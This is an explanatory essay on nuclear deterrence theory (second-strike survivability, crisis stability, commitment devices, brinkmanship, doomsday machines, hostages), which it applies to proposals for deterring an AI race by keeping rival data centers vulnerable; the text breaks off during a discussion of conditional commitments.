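# When Mutual Self-Destruct Commitments Can Stabilize a Technology Race

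## What is mutual deterrence, and when does mutually assured destruction hold?

A self-destruct commitment is an advance arrangement under which a state loses assets it values if it breaks a stated limit. The state may destroy the assets itself or leave that to a rival. Suppose two countries developing artificial intelligence (AI) agree to limit that development, and each keeps its largest data centers within reach of the other's missiles and without air defenses. If one country breaks the limits, the other can destroy its data centers. The hope is that neither will risk its data centers to gain a lead, so neither ever fires.

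The two countries have put their compute at risk, meaning the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI and the data centers that house them. Each country most fears that the other will gain a lead in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Breakout is the breaking of agreed limits, openly or secretly, to gain a decisive technological lead. Exposing the data centers deters breakout if the government considering it expects to lose more than it would gain. A threat that the government overlooks or doesn't believe has no effect on it. The arrangement must also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its strategy alone. Each must do best by keeping the limits when it expects the other to keep them and to punish a breach.

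Two recent proposals apply this reasoning to AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM, 2025) relies on threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, while mutually assured compute destruction (MACD, 2026) relies on an agreement to keep each side's data centers within the other's reach. Both names echo the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, when strategists worked out most of the logic.

### What mutually assured destruction requires

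Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is a situation in which each side can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after being attacked first. It requires both sides to have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked largely for the US Air Force, emphasized this requirement in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958): "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Most Western commentators in the late 1950s thought MAD followed almost automatically once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter objected that people counted weapons when they should have asked which weapons would still work after an attack.

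Wohlstetter's essay and the economist Thomas Schelling's work from about the same time yield five conditions for MAD. Each side's retaliatory forces must survive a first strike. The surviving forces must be able to do more damage than the attacker will accept. The victim must be able to tell that an attack has occurred and who launched it. Both sides must know that these three conditions hold for both sides. Command must be reliable, so that a real attack triggers retaliation and nothing else does.

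### Surviving the first strike

A state's ability to retaliate depends on how many of its warheads survive a first strike. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads. A first strike that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 100, enough to ruin any country on earth. One that destroys 99.9 percent leaves a single warhead, which may misfire or be intercepted. A state with only 100 warheads, all on submarines that its enemy cannot find, could retaliate with all 100, even against an attacker that can destroy 99.9 percent of the larger arsenal. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

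Wohlstetter argued that a country with ten obsolete bombers carrying hydrogen bombs would probably never deliver them against an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Even with the bombers at ten separate, heavily sheltered sites, he put the chance of any one surviving the attack on it at about one in a million. He was replying to a 1950s commentator who thought the ten bombers would deter such an enemy because nobody sane would accept being hit by ten hydrogen bombs.

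Having more missiles helps deterrence only because more of them survive an attack. Schelling supposed that a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the defender's.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs | Attacking missiles per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | half | about 200 | 1 |
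| 400 | three quarters | about 800 | 2 |
| 800 | seven eighths | about 2,400 | 3 |

Each further halving of the surviving missiles takes another full salvo, so the attacker's task grows faster than the defender's arsenal. Schelling concluded that this complicates disarmament, because a modest amount of cheating may let one side disarm the other when both have few missiles, whereas it takes an enormous buildup when both have many. The arithmetic assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. A discovery that exposed every weapon at once, such as a reliable way to track submarines, would invalidate it for arsenals of any size.

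A retaliatory force must also do more than survive an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which it must clear. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy targets that may have shelters. A bomber with a 70 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles has about a 17 percent chance of destroying its target. An advantage at one hurdle can be a handicap at another. Missile submarines are hard for an enemy to find, but in wartime they are also hard for their own commanders to contact, and their small missiles carry fewer decoys to confuse a defense.

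Dispersal, the popular remedy at the time, was expensive. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing about $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even after he allowed for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

### How much damage is too much

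Wohlstetter rejected "extinction" as a description of what an aggressor faced. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. He could imagine circumstances in which its leaders expected to lose considerably fewer in a nuclear war, provided they struck first and had prepared shelters. By his figures, five half-megaton weapons could be expected to kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Killing the same share would take about 60 if the city had blast-resistant shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if it had shelters deep in rock.

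He also thought that governments compare the damage from war with the consequences of holding back, not with zero damage. In a bad enough crisis, holding back may look worse. The Soviet leadership might face defeat in a peripheral war, a revolt spreading through its allies, or what it took to be an imminent American attack. It might then accept damage that it would find unacceptable in calmer times, so no fixed number of surviving warheads guarantees deterrence.

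### The fear of being second

The prospect of an enemy attack is the most dangerous of those motives, because each side can create it in the other. Schelling analyzed the problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either suspicion is a reason to fire first. Crisis stability means that neither side has this kind of incentive to strike first when conflict seems likely.

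Schelling built a small game to see when the incentive to attack prevails. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. If *h* is 0.5, peace is an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to hold back gets 1 by holding back and only 0.5 by attacking. War is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 0 by attacking and −0.5 by holding back.

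He then added a probability *P* that the other side attacks without reason, through madness, misjudgment or accident. Waiting is now worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so attacking is better once *P* is greater than 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5, each side can tolerate up to an even chance of such an attack. By the same formula, that limit would fall to 10 percent if surprise were worth 0.9 and rise to 90 percent if it were worth 0.1.

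Survivable forces act on *h* because a first strike cannot disarm a side that has them. Surprise then gains little, and the temptation to preempt weakens even between governments that deeply distrust each other. Adding weapons that a first strike can destroy does not reduce that temptation, because they are useful mainly to the side that fires first, and the enemy can see that. Wohlstetter compared two vulnerable forces to a Western gun duel, in which shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving.

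Schelling wanted to show how each side's suspicion increases the other's, but his game did not produce this spiral. When two calculating players both know *P*, they both attack at once if the risk is above the threshold. If it is below, further layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing. The spiral appeared only when he gave each side an imperfect warning system. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will act on weaker evidence to avoid missing a real one. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other government good reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

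So it helps a state if its rival feels safe. Schelling even said that the United States should perhaps not want to be the only country with invulnerable submarines, because a Soviet Union that worried about losing its forces to a surprise attack would be a danger to everyone. Wohlstetter objected on similar grounds to the medium-range Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They were too close to the Soviet Union to survive an attack, so they could deter very little. But they were well placed to strike first, and the Soviets might reasonably conclude that this was their purpose.

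### Vulnerability by treaty

In 1972 the superpowers wrote part of this logic into law with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted interceptors that might shoot down incoming warheads, even though they could protect a country's people. The 1,000-warhead example shows why. A hundred interceptors can do little against 1,000 warheads, but they might stop most of the retaliation if only 100 warheads remain after a first strike. A mediocre defense therefore helps a country most when it attacks first, and a rival that sees one being built has to wonder whether it is meant to support a first strike.

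The treaty barred each country from building a defense of its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The permitted locations fit the theory because they protect the people who would order retaliation or some of the missiles that would carry it out, while leaving nearly all the other cities exposed. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each country verified compliance through its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them.

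The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States closed its own in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. He argued that the two countries no longer needed to base their relationship on the power to destroy each other, and that the treaty stood in the way of defenses against terrorists and "rogue states", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* dates the formal withdrawal to June 13, 2002.

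The ABM Treaty, which lasted almost thirty years, is the best precedent for agreed vulnerability, but it is an imperfect one for data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their existing vulnerability in place, and neither had to move anything valuable within the other's reach. They also did not agree on what would justify an attack.

### Warning and command

To retaliate, a country must know that it has been attacked and where the attack came from. From the early 1970s, American satellites helped by detecting the heat of long-range missile launches and estimating the missiles' number and path. They gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from Soviet territory, but much less for missiles fired from submarines near the coast. Schelling also mentions a problem studied by the Australian political scientist Arthur Lee Burns, that a third country might start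 a war between two others by staging an attack whose source was unclear.

If an attack destroys the communication centers, an intact force may never receive its orders. If commanders guard against that by acting early or delegating authority, a mistake may start the war. Wohlstetter acknowledged that the alertness, dispersal and mobility that discourage a deliberate attack also raise the risk of an accidental one. He praised the Air Force's "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless they received a further order to continue. If they had instead flown on unless recalled, a false alarm and a broken radio could have led a single crew to start the war. Missiles cannot be launched provisionally in this way because nobody can reliably recall them.

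The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, describes American false alarms. On November 9, 1979, software simulating a Soviet missile attack passed from a test into the live warning display of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, for reasons nobody could fully reproduce. The simulated attack also appeared at the headquarters of the bomber force and the Pentagon's command center. The president's airborne command post took off without him, along with ten fighters. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the all-clear came after six minutes, by which point satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

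In June 1980, false alerts of a missile attack occurred again, twice within four days. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip that had replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages, so a report of no missiles became one of 2 and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

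The best-known Soviet false alarm depended on one officer's judgment. On September 26, 1983, three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, a new satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He reported a false alarm instead. According to Physics Today, he did so because he expected a real American attack to be a barrage, not five missiles, he doubted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* reports that the cause was sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds.

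In each of these episodes, people checked one kind of sensor against another and did nothing drastic. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarizes, warned that the same officers might have been jumpier if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, objected that safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was still under way. Both criticisms fit Schelling's model of warning. A low error rate in calm times does not show that the rate will be low in a crisis, when everyone is acting on less evidence. Survivable forces help here too, because a government confident that it could retaliate later can wait for better information.

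### Peace at the top, trouble below

Even if all five conditions hold, mutually assured destruction deters only all-out war. In *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*, Glenn Snyder (1965) pointed out that a stable nuclear balance may make smaller wars more likely, an idea now known as the stability-instability paradox. If neither side can start a nuclear war without ruining itself, neither will believe that the other would start one over a border province. Either may then conclude that it can take the province. A less stable balance, with more danger of escalation, might have deterred both from trying.

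The Kargil conflict of 1999 is a common illustration. About a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and the two armies fought for some weeks. Pakistan's nuclear weapons may well have encouraged the move. But India kept its forces from crossing the line, which suggests that the nuclear danger restrained the fighting once it had begun. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether nuclear weapons encourage or restrain limited fighting.

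Wohlstetter had already disputed the reassuring version of this idea, that small wars were likely but a general war improbable. He thought the two probabilities were linked, because a limited war between major powers could bring sudden reverses that made all-out attack look like the lesser risk. Given this objection, Snyder's paradox holds only in part. Governments may feel freer to fight small wars under a stable balance, but may misjudge how safe that is.

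### Was the balance ever secure?

Scholars still disagree about whether the superpowers had reached a lasting state of MAD. Robert Jervis (1989), in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, argued that second-strike forces had fundamentally changed international politics. A state could no longer protect itself by winning a war, so superiority in numbers gave little advantage, and rivals had strong reasons to avoid war and not to challenge the status quo. Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought deterrence was easy because small forces are simple to hide and move, and an attacker can never be certain of having destroyed them all. By his reasoning, even one surviving warhead might deter an attack, since few leaders would risk a city for anything they could hope to gain.

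Wohlstetter had rejected the appeal to uncertainty two decades earlier. He wrote that the defender's ignorance about the attacker's missiles does not deter the attacker, who knows more about them and chooses when to strike. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press updated that objection in *The End of MAD?* (2006). They modeled a surprise American strike on Russia's arsenal as it then stood, with most submarines in port and most mobile missiles in their garrisons, and found that it would probably destroy every long-range weapon. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that arsenals in general were becoming more vulnerable, because accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos and better sensors can find concealed weapons, and that a state could therefore lose a stalemate it once had.

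Their 2006 result depends heavily on surprise. If Russia had seen a crisis coming, it would have sent submarines to sea and dispersed its mobile missiles, and a planner would have had to promise an American president that not one missile would get through. Waltz's point has some force in that case, but less when an arsenal is small and has few hiding places, or when sensors are improving quickly.

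Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) examines the years when MAD should have been strongest. Green found American leaders in the 1970s who doubted that the stalemate would last and competed hard for an edge in missile accuracy and submarine hunting. They used arms control partly to steer the competition toward technologies where the United States led, which makes the ABM Treaty look less like a shared acceptance of vulnerability. Soviet leaders had doubts too, and in the 1980s they built Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system, largely because they feared that an American strike on them would leave nobody to give the order.

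Jervis's answer, in substance, was that leaders who sought nuclear advantage had misunderstood their situation. He may have been right about the weapons, but this is a weaker defense of MAD as a guarantee of peace, because deterrence depends on what governments believe. In Schelling's game, a government that wrongly believes an enemy's first strike could disarm it has the same reason to strike first as one that is right.

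## How can a state make others believe a threat that would also harm itself?

A second-strike capability lets a state retaliate after an attack but doesn't give it a reason to. By then deterrence has failed, and retaliation may only add to the damage. A rival that foresees this may doubt the threat, no matter how many missiles would survive an attack. A two-step game captures most of this credibility problem.

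A challenger decides whether to attack something the defender values, such as territory. If it attacks, the defender either yields or retaliates, and retaliation ruins both sides. The numbers below show how good or bad each outcome is for each side.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender yields | +20 | −40 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

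Solving the game starts with the last move, the defender's response to an attack. The defender loses 40 by yielding and 100 by retaliating, so it yields. The challenger can predict this, so it expects 20 from attacking and 0 from holding back, and it attacks. A speech promising retaliation makes no difference because it doesn't change these payoffs.

The empty threat can still be part of an equilibrium. If the defender plans to retaliate and the challenger therefore holds back, neither can gain by changing its own plan alone. The defender loses nothing by planning to retaliate as long as the challenger doesn't attack. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement, now called subgame perfection. Each player's plan must be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. The plan to retaliate doesn't meet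 this requirement, because once an attack has happened the defender does better by yielding. The only equilibrium that meets it is the one in which the challenger attacks and the defender yields.

Retaliation can deter even if it is uncertain. Let *c* be the challenger's estimate of the chance of retaliation. Attacking is then worth 20(1 − *c*) − 100*c*, or 20 − 120*c*, which is negative once *c* exceeds one sixth. A one-in-five chance would therefore deter the challenger. A larger prize raises the threshold, so if winning were worth 300, *c* would have to exceed three quarters. But a challenger that knows all the numbers in the table will estimate *c* to be zero. The remedies strategists have proposed are different ways of raising *c*.

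### Defenders who would rather fight

The challenger may not know the defender's payoffs. Some governments would find yielding worse than war, perhaps because they would lose power or their country would cease to exist. If yielding is worth −150 to such a government, it will retaliate without a device that forces it to. The challenger then has to guess whether it faces such a government, and *c* is the probability that it does.

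In *Perfect deterrence* (2000), Zagare and Kilgour built a theory in which players are always rational and a threat is credible only if its maker prefers conflict to losing. They objected that classical deterrence theorists treated governments as rational when deciding whether to attack, but relied on them to retaliate even when retaliation was irrational. In *Double Deterrence* (2023), Zagare complains that this inconsistency lets theorists reach almost any conclusion that suits their policy preferences. Some have welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, while others, starting from the same assumptions, oppose it for every state, including Iran and Ukraine.

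Zagare and Kilgour find that a credible threat to respond can sometimes make an attack more likely, and that a threat nobody believes can sometimes help keep the peace. The first result can occur because the effect of credibility depends on which side has it. Suppose the defender can resist an attack without ruining anyone, and the challenger must then either back down or fight on. If the defender expects the challenger to back down, it will resist and the challenger will gain nothing. But if the challenger's threat to fight on is credible, the defender may yield, which would make the attack worthwhile.

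The theory also allows for wars that nobody could have deterred. Zagare thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. The political scientist Stephen Walt dismissed this line of work as a reinvention of the older theory's central elements. That seems unfair in one respect, since classical theorists thought a state could create credibility, whereas Zagare and Kilgour argue that it depends on what the state wants. Their theory offers little help, though, to a government that would rather yield than carry out its threat.

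### Giving up the choice

Schelling proposed that such a government change its own incentives in advance. The power to constrain an adversary, he wrote, may depend on the power to bind oneself, which he called a paradox of bargaining. In his example, a buyer wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take the offer or lose the sale.

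The same method works in the two-step game. Suppose the defender puts up a deposit worth 70 to it, which it forfeits if it yields. It would then lose 110 by yielding and 100 by retaliating, so it would retaliate. The challenger sees this and holds back, and the defender keeps its deposit. A commitment device is any arrangement that removes or penalizes the later choice to back out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), by the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg, lists forfeits among four ways to make a self-harming threat plausible. The others are to bind oneself irrevocably, to make the victim unsure what would be rational, and to appear irrational, which Ellsberg noted Hitler did by being irrational.

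Governments rarely have anyone to hold a cash deposit, so they usually stake their reputations. They can also place soldiers where an attack would hit them. Schelling described American troops in Europe as a "trip wire" meant to convince the Soviet Union that a European war would involve the United States whether it wanted that or not.

Once deterrence has failed and the challenger has attacked, both the challenger and the defender want to escape the retaliation, so both have an interest in undoing the commitment. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Whoever holds the deposit must therefore be out of reach or have his own reasons to refuse. Vague terms also make the commitment easier to escape, because two parties who both dread the punishment will readily agree that the limit was not quite crossed. Schelling advised leaving as little as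 possible to judgment. The threat should attach to acts that everyone can see, such as carrying a weapon, even if what matters is its use.

A challenger may also advance in steps too small to justify a war. Schelling proposed dividing the threat as well, with a modest penalty for each step. The threatening state can then bear the harm of carrying out the first few penalties, which makes the rest easier to believe.

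If the challenger has already committed itself to attack, or cannot receive the message, a commitment to retaliate cannot deter it and only guarantees disaster. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions at the same time, each gets a payoff of −100.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's other remedy relies on the risk that a government may end up at war whether it chooses to or not. If a government says only that it *may* retaliate, the choice is still its own, and its rival can guess how it will choose. But in a crisis, someone may act on a false alarm or exceed their authority, and each side may misread the other. Even an orderly government's decision may depend on who happens to be in the room and what powers its leaders have delegated.

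Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that the state does not completely control. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, with the two adversaries roped together on it. Either one can put pressure on the other just by moving further down, where both may slip, without having to threaten to jump.

The two-step game shows why a threat to risk war can be credible. Suppose the defender answers an attack by sending troops to face the challenger's, and each month of confrontation carries a 20 percent chance of a ruinous war. After a month without war, the challenger can withdraw and get 0, or stay another month in the hope that the defender gives up, which is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100, or −4. So it withdraws. Expecting this, the defender prefers a month of risk, worth −20, to yielding, worth −40. The challenger can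 foresee the defender's response, so it expects −20 from attacking and 0 from not attacking. It therefore doesn't attack, even though neither government would ever choose the ruinous war.

The other side will respond only to a real risk, so the state making the threat must bear that risk too. Schelling imagined a driver who presses the accelerator to the floor to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands the threat and complies. The driver could not use speed this way if it were harmless below sixty miles an hour and certain death at sixty, because he needs a danger he can bear for a short time.

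Getting through such a crisis safely proves little about how dangerous it was. Schelling compared it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott question where the chance comes from. They stress that leaders must still consciously choose to use nuclear weapons, so the image of two people slipping down a slope is incomplete. They argue that human emotion brings chance into the bargaining in ways that the usual calculation of gains and losses does not predict. If they are right, the risk may be real, but no government can set it at 20 percent. The anger or humiliation that makes war possible may also make the other side less willing to withdraw.

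### How much risk each side will bear

Brinkmanship works only if the risk is high enough to move the challenger and low enough for the defender to accept. Ellsberg's notion of critical risk, the greatest chance of disaster at which standing firm is still worthwhile, gives both limits. A side that stands firm wins if the other gives way and suffers disaster if it does not. Setting the expected value of standing firm equal to the value of conceding gives

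critical risk = (win − concede) / (win − disaster).

| | Win | Concede | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 20 | 0 | −100 | 20/120, about 17% |
| Defender | 0 | −40 | −100 | 40/100, or 40% |

As found earlier, the challenger would accept a shared risk of war of at most one sixth, or about 17 percent. In this example, any shared risk between 17 and 40 percent would deter the challenger, since only the defender would accept it. War is equally bad for both, but the defender would accept more risk because it would lose more by conceding than the challenger would.

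Small weekly risks can add up to these limits within a year. Schelling mentioned a risk of 1 percent for each week that an enemy fails to comply, which accumulates to about 17 percent in 19 weeks and 40 percent in 51. A challenger would do better not to start a standoff it expected to last 19 weeks, and a defender would do better to yield if it expected the standoff to last a full year.

Ellsberg applied the same reasoning to surprise attack in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a talk he gave to economists in December 1960. The critical figure there is a threshold like the one in Schelling's surprise-attack game.

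If both sides knew all these numbers, the side with the lower critical risk would give way at once and there would be no crises. Political scientist Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) therefore models brinkmanship as a series of rounds between states that are each unsure of the other's resolve. In each round, a state can quit or raise the shared risk a little further. An irresolute state may win by bluffing, but two resolute states may each keep waiting for the other to quit until the disaster happens.

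Military strength hardly mattered in models of this kind, which compared only the two sides' willingness to run risks. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) gives it a role. A challenger that uses more force is more likely to prevail, but also creates more risk of nuclear escalation. Powell finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Two papers from 2025 take up the same trade-off. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models states that may fight a conventional war over a disputed asset, knowing that it could accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange. *Threading the Needle* argues that conventional threats can coerce even a nuclear-armed rival if, among other conditions, the challenger has a military option that can succeed while staying below the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.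 A threat on that scale is easier to believe because a government could expect to survive carrying it out.

### Machines that retaliate

A more drastic way to raise *c* is to take the second move out of the defender's hands. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, described one way to do this in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that the United States could build, for perhaps $10 billion, a device that would destroy all human life. It would lie thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country, and would go off if five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this looked like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered one would automatically kill his own people.

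Kahn then extended the idea to smaller offenses with a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer supplied with information about world affairs would blow up the world at the first violation. The Soviets would then hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code. Kahn expected the two codes to conflict from the first paragraph, since each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

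Kahn was arguing against the Doomsday Machine, though many later readers thought he was advocating it. He thought building one would be the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and that some people would find it more provocative than an attack. His main objection was that the machine was not controllable enough. A failure, however unlikely, would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Giving humans control of the trigger would not satisfy him either, because he thought no country would spend billions to give a few individuals power over all human life. He believed most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, than build the machine.

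According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine shows that these qualities can conflict. A response that nobody can stop is more persuasive to an enemy, but it also can't be stopped if it starts by mistake.

Kahn also described a "Homicide Pact Machine", which would automatically destroy only the two enemies. It had many of the same faults to a lesser degree. Its main advantage was that each country would be destroyed by the other's weapons and not its own, which Kahn said policymakers preferred even if intellectuals saw no difference. It worried him more in one way, because some people no longer found it bizarre.

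A doomsday machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Stanley Kubrick took the idea of such a machine from Kahn for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), as Ellsberg recalls in an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed the machine but not yet announced it when a rogue American commander sends his bombers to attack. A single explosion then sets it off.

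### What is known about Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system of the 1980s, is the closest real counterpart. The better-documented version is less automatic than the one in popular accounts, which often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe a computer that would launch Russia's missiles by itself. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies heavily on testimony from people who worked on Soviet weapons and command, describes rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet forces tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service in early 1985.

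In this account, a few officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. They could launch the command rockets only if the leadership had activated the system beforehand, contact with the leadership had been lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Much of this comes mainly from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who worked on the system, and outsiders have had little chance to check the details.

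Perimeter's present condition is known only from claims. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the Russian missile forces, told the weekly *Zvezda* that it still functions and "is even improved", according to a translation on the blog Russian Defense Policy. A Russian general has an obvious interest in having foreigners believe this. Perimeter can deliver an order to retaliate but does not protect the missiles, and Yesin admitted that by the time it came into operation, Russia could launch only those that had survived the first strike. That admission is easier to believe because it weakens his boast.

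The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, so it can hardly have deterred American leaders. Yarynich thought it was valuable because it restrained Soviet leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter did more for crisis stability than for the credibility of Soviet threats.

### The price of automation

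An automatic system is always running, so it could go off by mistake at any time. If the chance of that is 1 percent a year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one accidental triggering in 30 years is about 26 percent (1 − 0.99^30). If two rivals each build such a system, the chance that at least one goes off by mistake in that time is about 45 percent.

The numbers from the two-step game give a rough idea of whether the machine is worth this risk. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing 100 gives the defender an average loss of 1 a year. The defender loses 40 if it yields to an attack, so the machine is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 2.5 percentage points. A state that already faces little danger of attack would increase its expected losses by building one. The same calculation applies to proposals to automate the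 destruction of data centers, although an accident there would do far less harm than a nuclear war.

Schelling showed that if the risk of accidental punishment rises in proportion to the probability of deliberate punishment, the best threat is only just strong enough to deter. A watchdog that is keener to bite intruders, for example, is also more likely to bite the neighbors. In the two-step game, a system that responds to a real attack one time in five exceeds the one-sixth threshold. If its accident rate fell in the same proportion, to 0.2 percent a year, the risk over 30 years would be about 6 percent instead of 26. A prudent designer would want some margin, since the challenger may misjudge the odds.

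Nobody has measured the yearly rate for any of these systems, and a good safety record over a few decades is consistent with a wide range of rates. A Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study on assessing the likelihood that deterrence will fail used historical cases, expert judgment, engineering-style risk assessment and complex systems theory side by side. The 1 percent figure is best treated as an illustration of how quickly small risks accumulate.

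### Hostages

Most of these remedies accept that punishment will hurt the punisher, but an exchange of hostages can avoid this. A king who does not trust a neighbor's promise takes the neighbor's son as a hostage, and the neighbor knows what he will lose if he breaks his word. Schelling recommended studying such customs because they made agreements work between parties who had neither trust nor a court to appeal to. He saw the nuclear balance as a huge modern version, in which each side holds the other's population hostage without moving anyone.

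The economist Oliver Williamson examined the commercial equivalent in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A firm that wants a partner to invest in equipment useful only for their joint business may have to put something of its own at stake. This stake, or hostage, should be valuable to the giver and worth little to the holder. Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the ugly one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Suppose a party could gain 20 by breaking an agreement but would lose a hostage it values at 30. It will keep the agreement, since breaking it would leave it 10 worse off. But if the holder also values the hostage at 30, the holder has a reason to invent a breach and keep the hostage.

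Two things can still go wrong, and both did in a twelfth-century case that Friedman retells in *The Hostage Problem*. King Stephen of England was besieging John Marshall's castle and agreed to a truce in return for John's son William as a hostage. John used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated William's value to John, the mistake that interests Friedman. Stephen also could not bring himself to kill William, so the threat would have been weak even against a more devoted father. A hostage with no value to the holder removes the temptation to seize it but gives the holder no reason to carry out the punishment.

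Holding each other's populations hostage with nuclear weapons also leaves the credibility problem unsolved. A medieval king who had given no hostage in return could execute one at little risk to himself, but a government that destroys a rival's cities can expect to lose its own. Solving the problem requires a hostage that the holder can destroy without provoking a ruinous reply.

### Commitments that depend on each other

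Each side in a race may want to limit itself, but only if the other does too. Suppose two states each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing, so both race and get 1. If one state committed unconditionally to hold back, the other would race and leave it with 0. If each state instead commits to hold back only if the other does, they may never reach a decision, because each waits for the other's answer.

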